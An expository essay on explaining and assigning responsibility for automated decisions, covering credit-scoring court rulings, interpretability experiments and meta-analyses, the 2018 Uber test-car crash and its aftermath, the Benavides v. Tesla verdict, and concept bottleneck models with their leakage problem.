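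Jankov and Piernot write from professional experience and do not count how often such records are missing. An Austrian court case provides at least one documented example. On 14 April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit bureau. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by instalments or on invoice. Two years later the man asked the bureau for an explanation, and a lower court eventually ruled that it owed him one. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The right to an explanation requires a specific automated decision, and the lower court had found that the score could lead to a refusal but not that it did so in his case.

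The distinction makes sense as a reading of Article 22, which concerns decisions that actually affect someone. It also means that a claim against the bureau can depend on what another company did seven years earlier. The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, eased that difficulty in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) by presuming that a company that pays for a score is substantially influenced by it, unless someone shows otherwise. This seems the fairer starting point, because the bureau can ask its client what happened more easily than the applicant can.

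Credit bureaus have resisted being treated as the decision-maker. *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a report by the trade publication PPC Land, describes a bureau that denied making any automated decisions. The court disagreed, because other companies relied substantially on the bureau's scores when deciding whether to offer a contract. Bureaus could audit how their customers use scores, but the law firm Pinsent Masons finds it highly unlikely that this would be commercially viable or that customers would accept it in their contracts. Bureaus could instead have staff review scores before sending them out, but this would add a manual step to an automated business.

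A complainant can avoid some of these gaps by naming both companies. In August 2024 a customer represented by noyb filed a complaint against both the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The bureau had automatically rated the customer, and the supplier had then automatically refused a contract. According to noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870*, the data protection authority ruled the bureau's practice unlawful. Because the complaint covered both companies, the authority could trace the decision from the score to the refusal.

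Even that works only if the records still exist. Only the phone operator has the score, the pass mark and the refusal together, and it could save all three, along with the version of the formula used, at almost no cost. The bureau could require this in its contracts without auditing anyone. An applicant who asks two years later would then have a decision to contest, and the bureau would know which calculation it had to explain.

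## Experiments on people who are shown how a model works

The laws on credit decisions are based on the assumption that people can use an explanation. Researchers can test this by giving all participants the same model and showing only some of them how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018; final version 2021) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 paid participants in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

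### Pricing apartments with help from a model

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. It works much like the points formula in the loan example.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that predicted apartment prices from only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight inputs. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price in all but one case, so almost the only difference between the four groups with a model was what the screen showed about it.

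Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers had invented the final one, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the model's prediction, so the predicted price was $700,000 higher than for an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

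Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the model's output, but only when the model had two inputs. People who saw the coefficients of an eight-input model were worse at this than any other group.

Seeing the two-input formula did not make people follow the model more closely when they should have. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's prices were closer to the truth than the participants' own estimates, so people would have done better on average by copying them. But people who saw the formula departed from their model's prices about as much as people who saw only the eight-input model's prices departed from theirs. Those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this did not affect their estimates, and the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

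Surprisingly, every group with a model overestimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment compared with the group that had none, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. They did so even though their screens showed the cause of the mistake, a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones, gave the same result.

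### Why the coefficients hid the mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes for the difference. One is information overload, where people busy with a display full of numbers may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate of the price with their guess of the model's answer still on the screen. Those who knew the two-input formula could work out that the model's answer would be high, so they had a high number in front of them. Those who saw no formula apparently assumed that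 the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guess of its answer was too low, and this lower number moved their final estimate towards a more sensible price.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

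Since nobody had guessed the model's answer this time, that form of anchoring cannot explain the gap among people who saw no warning. If the coefficients had mainly made people trust the model more, the gap would probably have remained when people were warned. Overload is therefore the best explanation, although the researchers inferred it from people's estimates rather than measuring attention directly. They suggest flagging unusual cases automatically, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They tested only the warning directly.

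The researchers themselves used the coefficients to design the odd apartments, because they could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A credit manager who reviews a scoring formula before the bank adopts it has a similar task, while a branch employee with a queue of applicants is closer to the participants' position.

### Effect sizes from later studies

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have since examined whether AI advice and explanations improve decisions. They report an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points.

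*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set answers. It excluded numerical estimates such as apartment prices, so its evidence is separate from experiments on those estimates. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see whether it mattered if participants learned the correct answer after each case. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI.

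| Source | Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI answer with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI answer with explanation, against AI answer alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag | The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Berger and colleagues | Person with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
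| Berger and colleagues | The same, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with generative AI, against person alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Haag's figures largely confirm the apartment result for ordinary cases. People do much better with an AI's answer than without one, and an explanation adds little. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, since the studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest gains. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02, but this doesn't undermine the EU Court of Justice's suggestion that they might satisfy the right to an explanation. Haag's participants were making decisions with an AI's help, whereas CK wanted to contest a decision about herself.

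The generative AI studies look more favourable, but they do not establish that explanations helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in experiments where the AI explained itself, though they give no effect size. They call the finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as the task or the strength of the AI. A gain over unaided people also does not show that the explanation added anything to the AI's answer.

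Language models can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made participants rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Participants who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to follow it. Fewer participants did better than the AI when they also read a persuasive argument for its answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study, participants were right about a third of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw its explanation.

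In these newer results, as in the apartment experiments, explanations rarely helped people catch an AI's mistakes. The newer results provide less support for the stronger finding that transparency makes people worse at catching them. That effect disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a one-line warning.

### When explanations helped

The feedback results from Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations can help when people learn the right answer after each case, because they can then find out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Participants in the apartment experiments could not do this for the three-bathroom apartment, which did not exist and so had no true price. The evidence is still thin, since only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally.

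Explanations also help more when they tell people something they do not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews but hardly helped them judge the sentiment of a text, because the explanations added little that readers could not see for themselves. However, new information is not always enough. Participants in the apartment experiment did not know the bathroom coefficient and needed it, but they did not connect it with the apartment they were shown.

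Specialists may make that connection more easily if the explanation uses their own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI. The AI's explanations named the visual features that dermatologists use to tell the two apart and marked where it had found them. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

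The system displayed only its highest-confidence explanation. An earlier study, which showed doctors every explanation, including doubtful ones, found no significant gain. Chanda and colleagues think the extra information may have confused the doctors, which fits the overload account. But the earlier study also used a less accurate AI and gave doctors more to do. In the newer study, every dermatologist saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

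Other medical results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians' decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies. At least one of the gains it cites came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the AI's answer may account for much of that improvement. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces found AI assistance with explanations useful, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

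Explanations can sometimes help laypeople correct for an AI's mistake. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people read radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they moved towards the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction. The apartment results may have differed because an explanation of a single prediction can look wrong for that case, whereas a coefficient is the same for every apartment and may look reasonable until someone applies it to an unusual one.

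### Whom people blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations could make it harder to trace a harmful decision back to the people responsible for it, although advocates also expect explanations to make this easier. People blame someone partly for the reasons that person acted on. If a program gives reasons for rejecting an applicant, people may see it as something that acts on reasons and can therefore deserve blame. They may also see it as more capable, and people assign more blame to those who seem able to prevent a harm.

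An explanation can make the person affected look responsible too. Suppose a credit bureau tells the applicant with 55 points that she would have passed if she had used less of her available credit. This suggests that she controlled the outcome, although the bureau chose the factors and the phone operator set the pass mark. Some explanations give the person no control. For example, a refused borrower who learns that she has too little collateral may have no way to get more.

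A company that wanted to avoid blame could choose its explanations to encourage both impressions. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer models that people can read directly over models with explanations added afterwards, and call for binding regulation because they expect self-regulation to fail.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, three of the same researchers, then tested part of this argument in three experiments with 1,153 people (*Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023). In the first, participants read that a company's AI system had rejected a woman named Taylor for a programming job. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, or its stated reason was that she lacked experience or that she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved. In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI classified an emergency patient as non-critical,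 and in some versions the patient died.

Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation changed none of the blame ratings, although participants noticed that the system had provided one. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the company or hospital. Blame for the AI hardly changed and depended mainly on whether participants thought a machine could deserve blame.

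This is evidence against the prediction that a system attracts blame by giving reasons. It is equally a problem for advocates who expect any explanation to direct attention to the humans in charge, because here an explanation did so only when it revealed something wrong, such as a decision based on sex.

The rest of the argument remains open. The researchers did not ask how much participants blamed Taylor or the patient, so they could not test whether explanations make affected people look responsible. No company in the stories used an explanation to deflect blame. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the findings are not uniform.

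Other experiments measure how people divide responsibility between humans and AI without varying the explanation. They give little sign that the machine takes the blame:

- *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) finds that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a mistake, people shift it towards the person.
- In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), someone who followed advice shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, and the source of the advice did not affect punishment.
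- In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone. Software that restricted their options did not change how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

The human working beside the system is a more likely scapegoat, as with the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Auditors, courts and trained staff

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants $2.50 even if they misjudged the three-bathroom apartment. They deliberately studied laypeople, because many people who use models or are affected by their decisions are laypeople, but they caution that data scientists or specialists might behave differently. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what an organisation's own staff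 would gain.

An experiment like the apartment task, in which one person has a few minutes with each case, provides almost no evidence about whether a readable formula helps in an audit or a court case. An auditor can choose which cases to examine, recalculate them and spend weeks looking for a pattern. The recipients who sued Arkansas could show that the care software was wrong because they had a written method to compare it with. In a court case, the lawyers on one side also have a strong incentive to find the mistake that a hurried reader would miss.

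The blame ratings have a similar limit. Participants read a short story in which the facts were certain, and their answers had no consequences. The Robodebt inquiries had to establish what particular officials knew, hear their replies and apply a legal standard of proof. Lima and colleagues distinguish blame from accountability, though they think public blame can influence who has to answer for a harm.

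For trained staff, the main gap in the evidence is how they use a model over time. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so it cannot show whether an employee would learn a model's weak points over several months or stop reading its explanations after a week. Even so, an employee who has a minute to accept or correct each recommendation is in much the same position as the participants in the apartment experiment. Her employer could test whether she catches the model's mistakes by adding a few cases that the model is known to get wrong, as the researchers did.

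## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: what the record showed and who was punished

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software kept a running record of how it classified Herzberg, in ordinary words such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". Investigators used this record to find specific design faults. A court later convicted Vasquez, largely on facts that the record did not contain.

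### Objects, tracks and predicted paths

A modular self-driving system divides driving into stages, each of which passes on its results in a form that engineers can read. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, written for the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Uber's version worked:

1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, and the software assigned it a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".
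2. The software tracked the object from one sighting to the next and calculated its speed and direction.
3. It predicted the object's path from this track and from a goal that depended on the class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane.
4. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or steering.

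The class, track and predicted path are explicit representations. They are also faithful in the sense used for MYCIN's rules, because the planner used the same entries that an investigator reads.

Two features of the third stage mattered in Tempe. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. If a woman walks 1.4 metres towards the car's lane in one second, her positions at the start and end of that second show that she is crossing the road. The later position alone does not show whether she is moving.

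### The last 5.6 seconds

The entries below come from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
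| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded its record of her earlier movement across the road. Even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, when the class had lasted long enough for the software to use her tracked movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

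At 1.5 seconds the planner prepared to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her would now have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed.

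In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a process Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. If the software could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

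The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. The car had already been slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who saw only the speeds might conclude that it had been braking for Herzberg.

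The record also helps to rank the faults. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to maximum deceleration at the permitted rate, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Removing the delay alone would have made the impact slower but would not have prevented it. The car had a better chance of avoiding the pedestrian during the preceding four seconds, when the software was tracking her but predicting the wrong path.

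### From the record to repairs

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with a revised system. Most of the changes correspond directly to something in the record:

| Design at the time of the crash | Revised design |
|---|---|
| A change of class discarded the object's earlier positions | The software uses all earlier positions |
| A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal | The software can assign the goal of crossing the road there |
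| Braking waited one second in an emergency | The delay is gone |
| The car did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | It brakes hard to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off in self-driving mode | Volvo's system stays on |

Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Explicit representations make this kind of counterfactual test easy to interpret, since engineers can check whether the software assigned the right class and path as well as whether the car stops. However, Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

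Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

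The record is less informative about why the software misclassified Herzberg. In one passage the NTSB attributes the error to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere it explains that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it continuously classed someone as a pedestrian, so the lack of a crosswalk cannot have ruled out the pedestrian class altogether. The entries show that the class was wrong at 2.6 seconds, but not what in the sensor data led the software to choose "bicycle".

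### What the investigators had to find elsewhere

Uber could reasonably have expected pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but it had not designed its software to account for jaywalking.

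The NTSB accepted that a delay in braking might be reasonable in an experimental system if other safeguards made up for it, but Uber had weakened those as well. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

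Investigators learned about Vasquez's conduct mainly from the camera pointing at her. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked back at the road one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

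The final report also criticised Arizona, which did not require companies to apply for permission to test and still did not more than a year after the crash. If a car had an operator inside, the state imposed no safety conditions beyond those for ordinary traffic.

All this came from video, phone records, company documents and interviews. The object record could show that the software had left the operator to handle the emergency, but not that Uber had removed the second employee or that nobody had checked the recordings.

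### An independent investigator with access

The NTSB is independent of the companies and of the agencies that regulate them. It can subpoena witnesses and records, but according to its reports, Uber supplied the driving data and, at investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The group that examined the automation included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo adviser. This gave investigators people who could explain the design, but also made them partly dependent on the company under investigation.

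The investigators could check some of Uber's data against Volvo's modules, which had recorded the car's motion in the seconds around the impact. The overlapping data agreed. But the object classes came only from Uber's system, so the investigators had to compare them with the raw sensor output, which Uber had also provided.

Independent records were just as important for checking human testimony. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. She also said her personal phone was in her purse, but video from before the trip showed her placing a phone in the console.

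The video of the road was also misleading, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer holding a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet. The officer was easy to detect because the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver was looking for someone. The NTSB used a more cautious estimate that allowed for a bend in the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

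The agency's purpose is to prevent accidents, and it does not assign blame or legal liability. Federal law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This makes it an unusual forum, because it can obtain a company's explanation and judge it publicly but cannot punish the company. Its recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal regulator were not binding.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

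Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state eight days after the crash, long before the investigators published their analysis. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court decided how to divide the fault among the company, Vasquez and Herzberg.

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019) on a public safety campaign. The case went to a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk, who decided in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her letter (Polk, 2019) gives no reasons, so readers cannot tell whether she considered Uber's choices lawful or merely thought the evidence could not prove a crime. She decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report.

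Polk returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

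Her lawyers now said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at an Uber messaging app on a work phone on her knee. If so, her employer's own communications had distracted her. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the two accounts, and the record's entries about vehicles or bicycles could not have shown which was right.

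### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for failures in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had let a recurring pipe fault continue. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly handed control to the pilots. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the manufacturer already knew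 about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became widely known only after investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident attracts immediate publicity. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged.

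The outcome fits this pattern, and so do the experiments in which people shifted responsibility from an AI to the person working with it. Yet the case for holding Vasquez responsible is stronger than the case against the Air France pilots. They faced a confusing emergency, whereas she had a clear view of the road and could take control at any moment by braking or steering. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", according to NHPR. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and her training had covered jaywalkers and the ban on phones.

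People do that job badly, however. Research on automation has found that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, and the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of this. Her lawyer argued that by leaving her alone in the car, Uber had made a crash "not a question of if but when". The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. She clearly could not be expected to respond instantly to the final alert, but her duty to watch the road had begun long before it.

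Elish's argument is therefore weak as a defence of Vasquez but better as a criticism of how the case ended. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The criminal case dealt only with her inattention. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and paid a settlement, but it never had to defend its staffing or braking rules in court.

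### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

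The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at US$129 million, of which Tesla's share was about US$43 million, and added US$200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs and had admitted that he was not watching the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jurors could divide the fault between the driver and Tesla, which was not possible in the criminal case against Vasquez.

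Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file. After their expert recovered the data from the car's computer, Tesla located its copy and denied having hidden it deliberately. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected and to argue that it should have warned the driver. In Tempe, a public agency had obtained Uber's data and published a timeline, but the Tesla plaintiffs needed money and technical skill to get theirs.

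Autopilot in 2019 relied on learned image recognition, but programmers had written much of the code that chose how to drive. Tesla has since moved to neural networks trained to go from camera images to steering and braking. After a crash in such a car, video, speed and pedal data could still show what happened and whether the driver intervened. But an investigator might find no separate rule like the one that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. To learn why the car failed to brake, they would have to test the network, which would require the company's cooperation or a court order.

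## Neural networks built to decide through named concepts

A neural network that goes straight from an image to a decision keeps no entries like the "vehicle" and "bicycle" in Uber's record. A concept bottleneck model has to produce such entries, because it first scores a list of concepts that people can name and then decides from those scores alone. Early versions fell behind ordinary networks in accuracy, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea.

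The model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an image *x* and produces the concept scores, *c* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, predicts the answer from these scores alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). In one task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten signs that radiologists already rely on, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

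How *g* finds a bone spur is as hard to understand as any other neural network, but a radiologist can check the same X-ray for the spur. The second part can be much simpler. For birds, it was a weighted sum of the scores, much like the points formula in the loan example.

A radiologist can also correct the model. If it mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she changes that score and *f* recalculates the grade. Changing a score can also produce a counterfactual explanation, for example that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not scored the joint as too narrow. Such explanations show how the model's prediction depends on its scores, not what causes the disease. Swelling might help to predict arthritis without causing it, so changing the swelling score could change the predicted grade even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

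### Accuracy and correction in the 2020 experiments

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, *f* learns from the scores of an already trained *g*. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
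|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2 to 7 percentage points.

To test correction, the researchers replaced some of the model's scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This result is optimistic because no radiologist took part and every simulated correction matched the recorded label. The bird results were even more optimistic because the researchers had set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings.

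Correction could also make predictions worse. In one X-ray model, the researchers had set λ so low that training gave much more weight to the grade than to the concepts. Replacing that model's scores with the true values slightly increased the error, so *f* had learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the named concepts.

### How a "yellow wing" score can carry the species

Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have yellow wings, and "yellow wing" is the only concept a model has for telling them apart. If *f* received only a yes or no, it could only guess the species. But *g* produces a score between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as "yellow wing".

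| Photograph | Score | What a reader sees | What *f* predicts (B if above 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.71 | Yellow wing | A |
| Species B | 0.79 | Yellow wing | B |
| Species A, after a birder confirms the yellow wing | 1.00 | Yellow wing | B |

*g* recognises the species by something other than wing colour, perhaps the beak, and passes this information to *f* through the difference between 0.71 and 0.79. The model therefore identifies both birds correctly while appearing to rely on the colour of their wings. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage also breaks the correction mechanism. In the last row, the birder only confirms what the screen already showed, but the model switches to the wrong species.

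Joint training rewards this behaviour. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, scoring species A at 0.71 instead of 0.79 increases the concept error by about 0.11. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds, which would reduce the increase to about 0.001. Guessing between two equally likely species incurs a penalty of 0.69, and the model can avoid nearly all of it by telling them apart.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed measuring leakage with information theory. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of one concept is

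max(0, [I(*c*; *y*) − I(*c*\*; *y*)] / H(*y*)),

where I(*c*; *y*) is the information that the score gives about the answer, I(*c*\*; *y*) is the information that the true label gives, and H(*y*) is the amount needed to identify the answer. If species A and B are equally common, H(*y*) is 1 bit. The score supplies all of it and the label none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

### Detecting and preventing leakage

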